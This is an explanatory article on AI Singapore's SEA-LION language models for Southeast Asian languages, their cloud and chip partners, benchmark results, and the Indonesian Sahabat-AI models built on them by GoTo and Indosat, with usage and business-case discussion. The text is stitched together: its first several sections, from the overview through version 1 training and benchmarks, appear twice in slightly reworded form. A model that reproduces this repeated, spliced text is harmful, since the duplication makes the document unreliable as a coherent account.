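# SEA-LION's partners: AWS, Google, Sahabat-AI, Alibaba and uptake across Southeast Asia

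## What SEA-LION is and who helped to build it, 2023 to 2024

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of open language models for Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, along with English and Chinese. AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, has developed it since 2023. The National Research Foundation funds AI Singapore, and the National University of Singapore hosts it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the telecoms company Singtel have supplied computing power for SEA-LION. Since 2024, the team has built each new version on models that Meta, Google or another developer had already trained. Indonesian companies have in turn built their own model family, Sahabat-AI, on top of SEA-LION.

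AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* dates SEA-LION's launch to November 2023. A GovInsider trade article, *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, gives November 2022, which looks like a slip, since Singaporean minister Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025) places the start of the project in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) gives December 2023, within days of the launch of SeaLLM, a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba.

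The S$70 million (about US$52 million) mentioned in accounts of SEA-LION is the budget of the wider National Multimodal LLM Programme. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR announced the two-year programme on 4 December 2023, after SEA-LION's release. The National Research Foundation funds it. According to A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the programme would train researchers, give them access to high-end computers, and build on SEA-LION's "early outcomes" with a version of 30 to 50 billion parameters. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists two model families under the same S$70 million: SEA-LION and MERaLiON, a speech-and-text model that A*STAR launched in December 2024. Neither agency states SEA-LION's share of the budget.

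### Why the region's languages fare badly

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. The component that cuts text into tokens is the tokenizer, and its vocabulary usually comes from the statistics of a text sample. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Thai or Burmese word is split into several. The model has to process every token and can hold only a limited number at a time (2,048 in the first SEA-LION), so a Burmese document takes more processing and fills the space sooner than its English translation would.

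Southeast Asian text is also scarce. In Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*, Leslie Teo, AI Singapore's senior director for AI products, said that Southeast Asian content made up 0.5% of the training data of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023. Much of the text that is on the web is of poor quality, and Teo described pages of machine translation and search-engine keywords. At a 2025 briefing covered in Newsbytes.PH's *Google partners with AI projects to bridge Asian language barriers*, Pratyusha Mukherjee of Google said that much of the regional text in the standard web collections consists of advertisements and gambling messages.

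Computer Weekly also describes a demonstration of the result. The prompt asked, in Thai, what ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) is, and required an answer in Indonesian. Llama 2 could not say what ASEAN was and responded at length in English. SeaLLM identified it correctly but listed Venezuela as a member. SEA-LION gave a correct answer in Indonesian. One prompt is very little evidence, but it illustrates the kind of failure AI Singapore had in mind.

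### Version 1: everything from scratch

AI Singapore built the first version of SEA-LION itself, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training). The team also made its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. According to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION* page, the team tested several approaches and chose one that balances "fertility" (the average number of tokens per word) along with other factors.

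Teo's reason for building the model from scratch was copyright. Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data, and AI Singapore wanted a model that businesses could use without legal worry. It therefore used only non-copyrighted text, though Teo conceded that copyrighted text tends to be better.

AI Singapore designed *sea-lion-7b* for Southeast Asia but trained it mostly on English, because most of the available text was in English. According to its model card, the training data came to 980 billion tokens, of which 58% were in English and about 13% were in the nine Southeast Asian languages. The Southeast Asian share is 26 times Teo's figure for Llama 2, but Vietnamese alone accounts for half of it. The team had only 0.27 billion tokens of Lao and trained on them four times.

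Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 22 days on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, according to its model card, though Computer Weekly reported 26. At 22 days, that is about 135,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). AI Singapore then released the model with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could download, run and modify the trained parameters.

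SEA-LION was not very good in English. Its model card gives a score of 26.87 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing earns 25. Almost no tests existed for the region's own languages, so AI Singapore's researchers had written one, *BHASA* (2023), which covers eight tasks of understanding, generating and reasoning about text, with further sets that test grammar and cultural knowledge. Computer Weekly reports that the 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION came second to OpenAI's GPT-4 on reasoning and on translation into Indonesian, and beat GPT-4 at judging sentiment.

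Five of BHASA's six authors also appear in the team list on the version 1 model card, which casts doubt on Computer Weekly's description of the benchmark as independent of the work on the model.

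## What SEA-LION is and who helped to build it, 2023 to 2024

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of open language models for Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, along with English and Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, has developed it since 2023. The National Research Foundation funds the programme, and the National University of Singapore hosts it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the telecoms company Singtel have supplied computing power. Since 2024, the team has built each new version on models that Meta, Google or another developer had already trained. Indonesian companies have in turn built their own model family, Sahabat-AI, on top of SEA-LION.

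AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* dates SEA-LION's launch to November 2023. A trade article, GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, gives November 2022. That seems to be a mistake, since the Singaporean minister Tan (2025) says in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that the project started in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) gives December 2023, within days of the launch of SeaLLM, a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba.

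The S$70 million (about US$52 million) mentioned in accounts of SEA-LION is the budget of the wider National Multimodal LLM Programme. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR announced the two-year programme on 4 December 2023, after SEA-LION's release, with money from the National Research Foundation. According to A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the programme would fund researchers, give them access to high-end computers, and expand SEA-LION to 30 to 50 billion parameters. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists two model families under the same S$70 million: SEA-LION and MERaLiON, a speech-and-text model that A*STAR launched in December 2024. Neither agency states SEA-LION's share of the money.

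### Why the region's languages fare badly

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually with a vocabulary based on the statistics of a text sample. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Thai or Burmese word is split into several. The model has to process every token and can handle only a limited number at a time (2,048 in the first SEA-LION), so a Burmese document takes more processing and reaches the limit sooner than its English translation would.

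Southeast Asian text is also scarce. In Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*, Leslie Teo, AI Singapore's senior director for AI products, said Southeast Asian content made up 0.5% of the training data of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023. Much of what is on the web is junk, such as the machine translations and search-engine keywords Teo described. Newsbytes.PH's *Google partners with AI projects to bridge Asian language barriers* reports that Pratyusha Mukherjee of Google made a similar complaint at a briefing in August 2025, saying that a lot of the regional text in the standard web collections consists of advertisements and gambling messages.

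Computer Weekly also describes a demonstration in which the models were asked in Thai what ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) is and told to answer in Indonesian. Llama 2 gave a long reply in English that didn't answer the question. SeaLLM identified ASEAN but listed Venezuela as a member. SEA-LION answered correctly in Indonesian. One prompt proves very little, but it shows the kind of failure AI Singapore had in mind.

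### Version 1: everything from scratch

AI Singapore built the first version of SEA-LION entirely itself, in sizes of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training). The team also made its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. On AI Singapore's *SEA-LION* page, the team explains that it tried several approaches and considered factors including "fertility", the average number of tokens a word breaks into.

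Teo said AI Singapore trained the model from scratch because of copyright. Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data, and AI Singapore wanted a model that people could use without worrying about legal problems. It therefore used only non-copyrighted text, though Teo acknowledged that copyrighted text can improve performance.

AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* model card lists 980 billion training tokens, about 13% of them in the nine Southeast Asian languages. That share is 26 times Teo's figure for Llama 2, but Vietnamese accounts for half of it. Although the model was designed for the region, 58% of its training tokens were English. For Lao, the team had only 0.27 billion tokens and trained on them four times.

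Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 22 days on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, according to its model card (Computer Weekly reports 26 days). The card's figures work out to about 135,000 GPU-hours, or hours of running a single chip. AI Singapore then released the model with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could download, run and modify the trained parameters.

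SEA-LION was not very good in English. It scored 26.87 on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25. Few tests existed for the region's own languages, so AI Singapore's researchers had written one. *BHASA* (2023) covers eight tasks of understanding, generating and reasoning about text, and also tests grammar and cultural knowledge. Computer Weekly reports that SEA-LION came second to OpenAI's GPT-4 on reasoning and on translation from English into Indonesian, and beat it at judging sentiment.

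Computer Weekly also describes BHASA as independent of the work on the model, but five of the benchmark's six authors appear in the team list on the version 1 card, which suggests otherwise. BHASA later grew into SEA-HELM. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark into classic language tasks, abilities specific to large language models, regional linguistics, culture and safety. At that point it covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore uses this benchmark to compare SEA-LION with its rivals, so it is evaluating its own models with its own test. The code is public and one of the authors works at Stanford, so outsiders can at least check the scoring.

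### Versions 2 and 3: a head start from Meta and Google

In 2024 AI Singapore stopped training from scratch. For version 2, it took Meta's Llama 3 as a starting model and trained it further on raw text, a process called continued pre-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but its parameters start from values that already encode grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The team also cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a sixth of the version 1 rate, which helps keep new text from overwriting old skills.

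The model card for AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B* lists 48 billion training tokens, with eight billion each in Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese and the rest in English and code. Version 3 returned to eleven languages, used 200 billion tokens, and was built from more than one starting model.

| Model | Starting model | Tokens | Chips and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 7B | none | 980 billion | 256 A100s, 22 days | about 135,000 |
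| Version 2, 8B | Llama 3 | 48 billion | 64 H100s, 2 days | about 3,100 |
| Version 3, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | 64 H100s, 6 days | about 9,200 |
| Version 3, 9B | Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 64 H100s (plus 8), 10 days | 15,400 to 17,300 |
| Version 3, 70B | Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | 64 H200s, 200 hours; 128 H100s, 495 hours | about 76,200 |

Version 2 took about 2% of version 1's GPU-hours. That figure somewhat overstates the saving, because version 2 covered fewer languages and used H100s, which are a generation newer than version 1's A100s and a good deal faster. But even the Gemma-based model, with all eleven languages, needed roughly an eighth of version 1's hours, and the 70-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of version 1, needed little more than half. The later models needed less training because Meta and Google had already done the most compute-intensive part. An independent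 paper, *OpenSeal* (2026), describes the same advantage in terms of skill, saying that adapting a strong multilingual model keeps its English and Chinese and gives "a significant head start" on better-resourced regional languages such as Indonesian and Thai. The head start is presumably smaller for less-resourced languages such as Lao.

In exchange, the team gave up control over most of the text its models learned from, even though it had avoided Llama 2 specifically to keep that control. It also took on other companies' licence terms. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe the small version 3 models as MIT-licensed, but AI Singapore's model card for the Gemma-based one lists Google's Gemma licence.

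SEA-LION also lost its own tokenizer in versions 2 and 3, for which AI Singapore used the default tokenizers of its starting models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes two ways to improve on a default tokenizer. A developer can add tokens to the existing vocabulary, which suits a tokenizer that already mostly works, or train a new one, which requires the complete pre-training run that a starting model is meant to avoid. AI Singapore did neither, so the quality of the default tokenizer became a reason to prefer one starting model over another.

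The SEA-LION team then adopted Gemma 2, Google's open model. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer "performs better when applied to the languages we have in our region". The team found that it had more tokens for those languages, and chose the 9-billion-parameter size because many places in the region cannot afford to run much larger models. Google published that account to promote Gemma, so the SEA-HELM benchmark scores are a useful check. Ng and colleagues measured 55.33 for Gemma 2 before any regional training, against 44.58 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 41.48 for Llama 3.1. All three were instruction-following versions with under 10 billion parameters. Tamil accounts for a lot of the gap. On the core language tasks in Tamil, Gemma scored 52 and Llama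 15.

Ng and colleagues chose the mix for the 200 billion tokens by first testing different mixtures in small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55% regional languages, 25% English and 20% code, and they credit the English with limiting "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during new training. The 55% includes Chinese. Based on the breakdown for the 70-billion-parameter model, Southeast Asian languages make up about 42%, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese together make up 3%.

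The team then moved on to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. It trained the small models on about 9.5 million question-and-answer pairs, mainly English ones on reasoning, mathematics and code, and then on 7.3 million more, largely in regional languages. Larger Gemma and Qwen models had generated five million of the second batch. Next, the team trained the models to give answers that people prefer. At several points it also merged them with related models, combining their parameters into a single model, to recover abilities that an earlier step had damaged.

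The finished Gemma-based model scored 69.35 and the Llama-based one 61.84. Regional training added about 20 points to the score of Llama, the weaker starting model, and 14 to Gemma's. These averages cover only Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. Ng and colleagues had no adequate benchmark for languages such as Lao and Khmer, so a Cambodian bank, for example, cannot use the scores to judge how well the models handle Khmer.

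### Whose chips

AWS supplied all the computing recorded on the model cards for the 7-billion-parameter version 1 and for version 2, but only about 17% of the GPU-hours recorded for the largest version 3 model, *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*. AI Singapore's card for that model lists two stages. The first ran on 64 NVIDIA H200 chips at AWS for 200 hours (12,800 GPU-hours), and the second ran on 128 H100s at Singtel for 495 hours (63,360 GPU-hours).

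The AWS stage covered the first 9,000 of 47,684 training steps, or 19%, using 17% of the GPU-hours. That is about 15% more steps per GPU-hour than at Singtel. The H200 chips used at AWS are faster, and smaller clusters like the one there also tend to lose less time passing data between machines.

The sources conflict on where the Gemma-based model was trained. Ng and colleagues write that they trained both small models on AWS, but AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3* card lists Singtel hardware, including the number of machines. Both give a training time of ten days. Singtel seems more likely, because the card is more specific and the paper covers two models in one sentence. If that is right, most of version 3's training ran on Singtel hardware. None of these documents gives a price or mentions a discount, so it is unclear whether either company donated anything or just had AI Singapore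 as a customer.

### What the other partners promised, and what arrived

Besides renting out chips, Amazon had its research and high-performance-computing teams advise AI Singapore on making the training efficient and avoiding errors, according to Computer Weekly. In Amazon's announcement, Teo credits the cloud service with letting the team build the 3-billion-parameter model in three months. Amazon also promised that SEA-LION would be on SageMaker JumpStart, its catalogue of ready-made models, by February 2024. It probably did appear there. The *SEA-LION 7B* page on CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, has a model identifier in JumpStart's usual format, though this is only a hint.

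Google's first big promise was that Google Research would work with AI Singapore to build datasets for training and testing models, starting with Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Filipino and Burmese. *AI Singapore Collaborates With Google To Enhance Datasets Used To Train LLMS* (Chua, 2024) dates the announcement of this work, called Project SEALD (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network Data), to 12 March 2024. The partners also planned to develop translation models, write guidance on building instruction datasets and publish recipes for pre-training, and they promised to release the datasets and other output as open source. One intended use was communication with migrant workers in Singapore, many of whom speak a regional language better than English.

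AI Singapore's *Building a More Inclusive AI Future, Together in Southeast Asia* describes a summit in May 2024 where the partners reported on their collection of cultural data to researchers from Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. By the August 2025 briefing, SEALD had gathered tens of thousands of responses on subjects such as social norms and cultural identity. However, no dataset seems to have been released under the SEALD name. AI Singapore's undated *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network Data* page announces an "imminent release" but offers no download.

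The collaboration produced Aquarium, an open platform where people can find and contribute language data. AI Singapore's *Breaking Barriers, Building Bridges* announced at a later summit in Bangkok that it was coming soon, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported in November that it had launched. Google's *Expanding our AI investments in Singapore* promises Aquarium a further US$1 million from Google.org, the company's charitable arm. AI Singapore also says it has shared more than a trillion tokens of regional text. Either Aquarium or this shared text may include some unlabelled SEALD material, but its tens of thousands of responses cannot account for most of a trillion tokens. AI Singapore made its main published text collections by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

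Google's clearest contribution was Gemma, which AI Singapore could have downloaded without a partnership. The March 2024 announcement also covered a listing of SEA-LION on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's model catalogue, but gave no date for it.

IBM's part was smaller. On 28 May, IBM (2024) announced a memorandum of understanding in which it agreed to test SEA-LION on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses, add the model to a library of sample applications, and work with AI Singapore on governance features. The announcement describes all of this as future work.

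NVIDIA, which made the chips used for all the training in the table, also hosted the model. NVIDIA's *Regional LLMs SEA-LION and SeaLLM Serve Languages and Cultures of Southeast Asia* describes how the company tuned SEA-LION and Alibaba's SeaLLM to run faster on its hardware and put both in its online catalogue, where developers could try them on free credits. NVIDIA's *sea-lion-7b-instruct* documentation restricts the hosted model to demonstration, not production use. NVIDIA has since marked the service as deprecated and tells users to move to another model. But its role in the project has grown, as *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from September, is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 model.

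## Sahabat-AI: the Indonesian models built on SEA-LION, 2024 to 2026

Sahabat-AI is a family of open models for Indonesian and several of Indonesia's regional languages. Two Indonesian companies started it: GoTo, which runs the ride-hailing and delivery app Gojek and the payment app GoPay, and Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the country's second-largest mobile carrier. They presented the first models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, at Indonesia AI Day in Jakarta in November 2024. Both were SEA-LION models that GoTo and AI Singapore had trained further.

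### Who built it

NVIDIA's account of the launch leaves out SEA-LION. In *Indonesia Tech Leaders Team With NVIDIA and Partners to Launch Nation’s AI*, Gomes writes that Indosat developed Sahabat-AI by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 8B with NVIDIA's NeMo software, and that the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra helped build it. GoTo also described Indosat as its co-developer, according to TelecomDrive's *Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, GoTo Launch Sahabat-AI LLM in Indonesia*.

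The model card for the 9-billion-parameter version, GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, lists GoTo and AI Singapore as the developers, Indosat only as "co-initiator", and Tech Mahindra as a supporter. It also lists different training software, MosaicML Composer. The 8-billion-parameter model does use Llama 3, but by way of SEA-LION version 2.1, according to Featherless AI's *Sahabat-AI/llama3-8b-cpt-sahabatai-v1-base* (2025), which lists the same two developers. The cards are more detailed than the launch publicity and probably more reliable. Indosat and Tech Mahindra may have fine-tuned another version for Indosat's own chatbot, which would explain NVIDIA's account.

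The 9-billion-parameter card lists 28 people from AI Singapore and 10 from GoTo. All 28 also appear on AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct* card, which has one more name. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the project was mostly Singaporean, since AI Singapore apparently listed nearly its whole SEA-LION team, whatever each person did. Its own card credits "our partners at GoTo" with the training.

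Indosat mainly contributed computing power. Its subsidiary Lintasarta runs GPU Merdeka, a cloud service with NVIDIA chips in Indonesia. DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI* reports that this service supplies the project's GPUs.

The partners also included four Indonesian universities and two media groups, Kompas Gramedia and Republika. GoTo's model card credits them with helping to "train and enrich" the model in Indonesian, but the only news sources it lists in the training data are Voice of America and Global Voices, so the media groups' contribution is unclear. The universities' role is clearer for the 2025 model, whose card lists more than two dozen university contributors. That model added Balinese and Toba Batak, and some of the contributors came from universities near those languages' homelands, Udayana University in Bali and the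 University of North Sumatra.

### From Gemma 2 to Sahabat-AI

GoTo and AI Singapore built the 9-billion-parameter model by training the Gemma-based SEA-LION version 3 on about 50 billion more tokens. SEA-LION's Indonesian corpus supplied 53% of those tokens, and Indonesian wikis and news another 2%. About 28% were English and 11% were code.

Javanese and Sundanese each made up 3% of the training tokens. Between 70 and 80 million people speak Javanese, but the team had only 0.92 billion tokens of it, and 0.39 billion of Sundanese. To reach 1.5 billion tokens each, the team repeated the Javanese text 1.6 times on average and the Sundanese text 3.8 times.

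This round took seven days on 32 H100 chips, or about 5,400 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what AI Singapore had used for the SEA-LION parent. Post-training took much less compute. NVIDIA's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* (2025) lists six hours on eight H100s and about 770,000 instruction-answer pairs, more than half of them in Indonesian.

The developers compared the base models (before post-training) on SEA-HELM. The English column below comes from separate reasoning and knowledge tests, so its numbers are not comparable with the others.

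| Base model | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 58.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 13.3 |
| SEA-LION version 3, 9B | 62.4 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 22.0 |
| Sahabat-AI, 9B | 60.0 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 19.6 |
| SEA-LION version 2.1, 8B | 49.2 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 12.8 |
| Sahabat-AI, 8B | 53.5 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 13.9 |

The extra training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's Javanese score by 6.5 points and its Sundanese score by 5.5. AI Singapore's earlier round of training had not improved the model's Javanese, which was not among the eleven languages used. So a fairly small amount of text in a neglected language seems to help a lot, even when the developers have to repeat that text in training.

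The 2.4-point drop in the Indonesian score is harder to explain, since Indonesian made up over half of the new text. That text came mostly from SEA-LION's own corpus, so the model may already have seen much of it. If so, it would have learned little new Indonesian while its parameters shifted to fit Javanese and Sundanese. The English score fell by about as much, which is consistent with this explanation.

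The fall could also be partly due to chance. Each dataset contributed only 100 to 1,000 examples, and a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. Averaging over several tasks reduces the error, but a two-point difference is still weak evidence. Chance is less likely to explain the Javanese and Sundanese gains, because the 8-billion-parameter model improved even more in both, by 12 and 16 points.

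A bigger problem is that the developers ran the tests themselves, and the largest gains are on the Javanese and Sundanese tests they had added to SEA-HELM.

For a company choosing a chatbot, the post-trained versions matter more. Sahabat-AI's scored 64.2 in Indonesian, against 63.4 for Google's instruction-following Gemma 2. On IndoMMLU, a set of Indonesian school exam questions that includes local languages and culture, it got 62.6% against Gemma's 61.4%. On these tests, a business whose customers write in standard Indonesian would have gained little by choosing Sahabat-AI over Gemma 2. Scores improved more in Javanese, by 8 points, and in Sundanese, by almost 6. The results omit SEA-LION version 3's instruction-following model, so they do not show how much of the improvement GoTo added.

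### The 70-billion-parameter model

On 2 June 2025 the two companies launched a much larger model with a public chat service, available at sahabat-ai.com or, according to TechNode Global, under "Popular Services" in the GoPay app. GoTo's model card, *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT*, lists Balinese and Toba Batak in addition to the earlier languages. The model can handle up to 128,000 tokens at a time, compared with 8,192 for the first versions.

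The model needs only two H100 chips because of its size. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and two H100s hold 160. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also fits on two H100s, so the chip count isn't evidence of the unusual efficiency that DealStreetAsia attributes to the model.

It is less certain that this model descends from SEA-LION than that the first two do. Its card lists the Llama 3.1 tokenizer and licence but no parent model. AI Singapore released its own 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION under the same licence, so the parent could be either SEA-LION or Llama 3.1 itself. The best evidence for SEA-LION is GoTo's Hugging Face page, which describes a suite of models from 8 to 70 billion parameters with "SEALION-based foundations". AI Singapore also co-developed the model, and it would have been odd for it to ignore the Indonesian training it had already funded. SEA-LION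 is probably the parent, but GoTo's description covers the whole suite and doesn't confirm the parent of this particular model.

The card describes the tests the developers ran but gives no scores, and refers readers to Sahabat-AI's own leaderboard.

The developers did not align the first Sahabat-AI models for safety, meaning they did not train them to refuse harmful requests. They report that they aligned the 70-billion-parameter model "for general safety topics", but they still tell anyone who builds on it to do their own safety training and security work, and they accept no liability.

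### How many people use it

According to Google DeepMind's promotional page about SEA-LION, 38 million monthly GoPay users have access to Dira, GoTo's voice assistant. This is the largest figure associated with Sahabat-AI. The page also describes SEA-LION as used by millions of people, and the GoPay figure is the only one there that comes close to supporting this.

Some GoPay users with access to Dira never open it, and not every request to Dira necessarily goes through Sahabat-AI. GoTo does not appear to have published how many users open Dira or how many of its requests Sahabat-AI handles. GoTo introduced Dira to a select number of GoPay users in July 2024, according to The Jakarta Post's *GoTo rolls out new AI strategy* (2024). The assistant is older than Sahabat-AI, so it must at first have run on something else.

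GoFood, GoTo's food-delivery service, offers better evidence of uptake because it uses Sahabat-AI for a specific task in a working product, and customers benefit without having to seek out an AI assistant. Indonesians type the same dish in many different ways, and GoTo uses Sahabat-AI to work out what they want where a keyword search would fail. DealStreetAsia reports that this has helped turn more searches into completed orders, though GoTo gave no figures.

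By June 2025, developers had downloaded the models from Hugging Face more than 35,000 times. Downloads are also weak evidence of use, since one developer can download a model repeatedly without building anything with it.

Other uses date from the 2024 launch, when some were still plans. Gomes describes an Indosat chatbot that answers questions about identity cards and taxes, tools for banks from the consultancy Accenture, and health-care agents from the US company Hippocratic AI. It's unclear how many people any of these reached.

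In February 2026 Indosat and Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs launched a Sahabat-AI phone app. *Indonesia launches Sahabat-AI app to drive local AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes it as a general assistant for chat, search, coding, images and video, with guardrails that the partners say reflect Indonesian social norms. According to Indosat's store description, reproduced in AppGoblin's *Sahabat AI*, the app balances traffic between the "home-grown" model and unnamed "Frontier models", so a count of its users would overstate the use of Sahabat-AI's own model. The description mentions only Indonesian, Sundanese, Javanese and English, the languages of the 2024 models, so it is unclear whether the app runs the larger model.

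Indosat does not seem to have published a user count. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, explained in an April 2026 interview that the company had not promoted Sahabat-AI in a way that would drive daily and monthly users (Gordon, 2026, *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*). Two months earlier, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, had urged all Indonesians to use the app.

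### The case for a sovereign model

Sinha and the Indonesian government defend Sahabat-AI mainly as "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls and can adapt to its own needs. The cultural part of the argument is that a model trained elsewhere will carry another country's biases. "The LLM is not neutral," Sinha told Gordon. In the same article, Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI builds a Cantonese model, makes the more practical argument that banks and governments cannot use a model that misunderstands the people they serve.

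Sahabat-AI's results support this for Javanese and Sundanese, but only weakly for Indonesian, where Google's Gemma 2 was already nearly as good. A few tests of language and school knowledge also cannot show whether a model reflects a foreign outlook.

Control over data is another part of the argument. At the June 2025 launch, Indosat said that all the data and chips serving the model were in Indonesia or on users' own servers (Lim, 2025, *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’*). This helps a bank that cannot send customer records abroad, but the advantage comes from open weights and local chips. An Indonesian company could have the same control by running unmodified Gemma or Llama in the same data centre. Indosat does not say where the frontier models in its 2026 app run, so it is unclear whether the promise holds for the app.

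Indonesia has even less sovereignty over the technology. Google and Meta made the base models and set their licence terms, a Singaporean state programme co-developed the Indonesian versions, and the chips come from NVIDIA. Indosat's two largest shareholders, Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, together own 65.6% of the company, while the Indonesian government owns 9.6%.

The argument that Sahabat-AI builds skills is stronger. Sinha told Gordon that a country without human capital "will never become sovereign". GoTo and Indosat say they have trained more than 500 Indonesian engineers and let students work on the model. That experience would remain useful even if Sahabat-AI were abandoned.

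### A business case still to come

Indosat has not disclosed what it spent on Sahabat-AI, but in 2025 it hoped to earn the money back. Lim reports that a popular chat service could lead customers to buy more mobile data, that their questions would help improve the model, and that Indosat might later sell AI services to call centres or charge for a premium search tool.

By the following spring, Sinha was openly unsure of the business case for Sahabat-AI. If he asked his team to make one, he told Gordon, "They don't know how." He said he was confident that one would emerge, and for now described Sahabat-AI more as a platform to support Indonesian start-ups.

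Meanwhile, Indosat was promoting Google's Gemini, a competitor to Sahabat-AI. VOI, an Indonesian news site, reports that customers of Indosat's IM3 and Tri brands can get Gemini at no extra charge when they buy certain data packages. According to Pilar.id's *Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison*, the offer lasts up to six months. When Sinha presented Indosat's results to analysts in April 2026, he highlighted the Google partnership and said he saw more room to raise revenue per user.

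The deal makes commercial sense because Gemini gives people a reason to buy a data package, and Google pays to develop it. But it also gives Indosat's customers less reason to open Sahabat-AI, which competes with Gemini on the same phones. The deal doesn't set Indosat apart for long either, since its rival XLSmart began a similar six-month offer on 2 July (Harry, 2026, *XLSMART Gandeng Google*).

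Indosat's larger bet is on renting out computing power. By May 2025 it was selling AI services to more than 20 Indonesian firms, including banks and commodities companies. In August 2026 it launched Zankore, an infrastructure business for the Asia-Pacific region that aims for 1 gigawatt of NVIDIA-based capacity, according to company-supplied text in The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). Customers who rent computing power can run any model on it, so the business could succeed without Sahabat-AI.

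In October Sinha said that Indosat's AI investments were beginning to make a real contribution to the business. Harian Jogja's *Indosat Tumbuh Double-Digit, Perkuat Bisnis Telekomunikasi untuk Kembangkan AI* (2026), an advertorial, reports revenue of 45.8 trillion rupiah for the first nine months of the year, up 11%. It attributes the growth partly to AI that tailors offers to each mobile customer, which is a different use of AI from a national language model. But analysts expect the AI business to add materially to Indosat's profit in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, according to Soenarso's *Masa Pembuktian Bisnis AI ISAT Diramal Baru Mulai 2027, Ini Indikator Kuncinya* (2026).

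### GoTo and Indosat in 2026

The two founders now seem to be pursuing separate projects, though neither has announced a split. GoTo labels its models "GoTo-AI" on Hugging Face, while Indosat publishes the app under the Sahabat-AI name. Neither Tarre nor Marketing-Interactive's *Indosat launches Sahabat-AI app in push for locally rooted, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions GoTo in connection with the app's launch. But in May, Gordon still described the model as jointly developed.

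In November 2025 GoTo also replaced Patrick Walujo, the chief executive who had launched Sahabat-AI, with Hans Patuwo, its chief operating officer. Poh (2025), in *GoTo taps new CEO in step toward game-changing Grab takeover*, reports that people expected the change to speed up a takeover by Grab, GoTo's Singapore-based rival. Patuwo had presented Dira in 2024, so he knows GoTo's AI work well.

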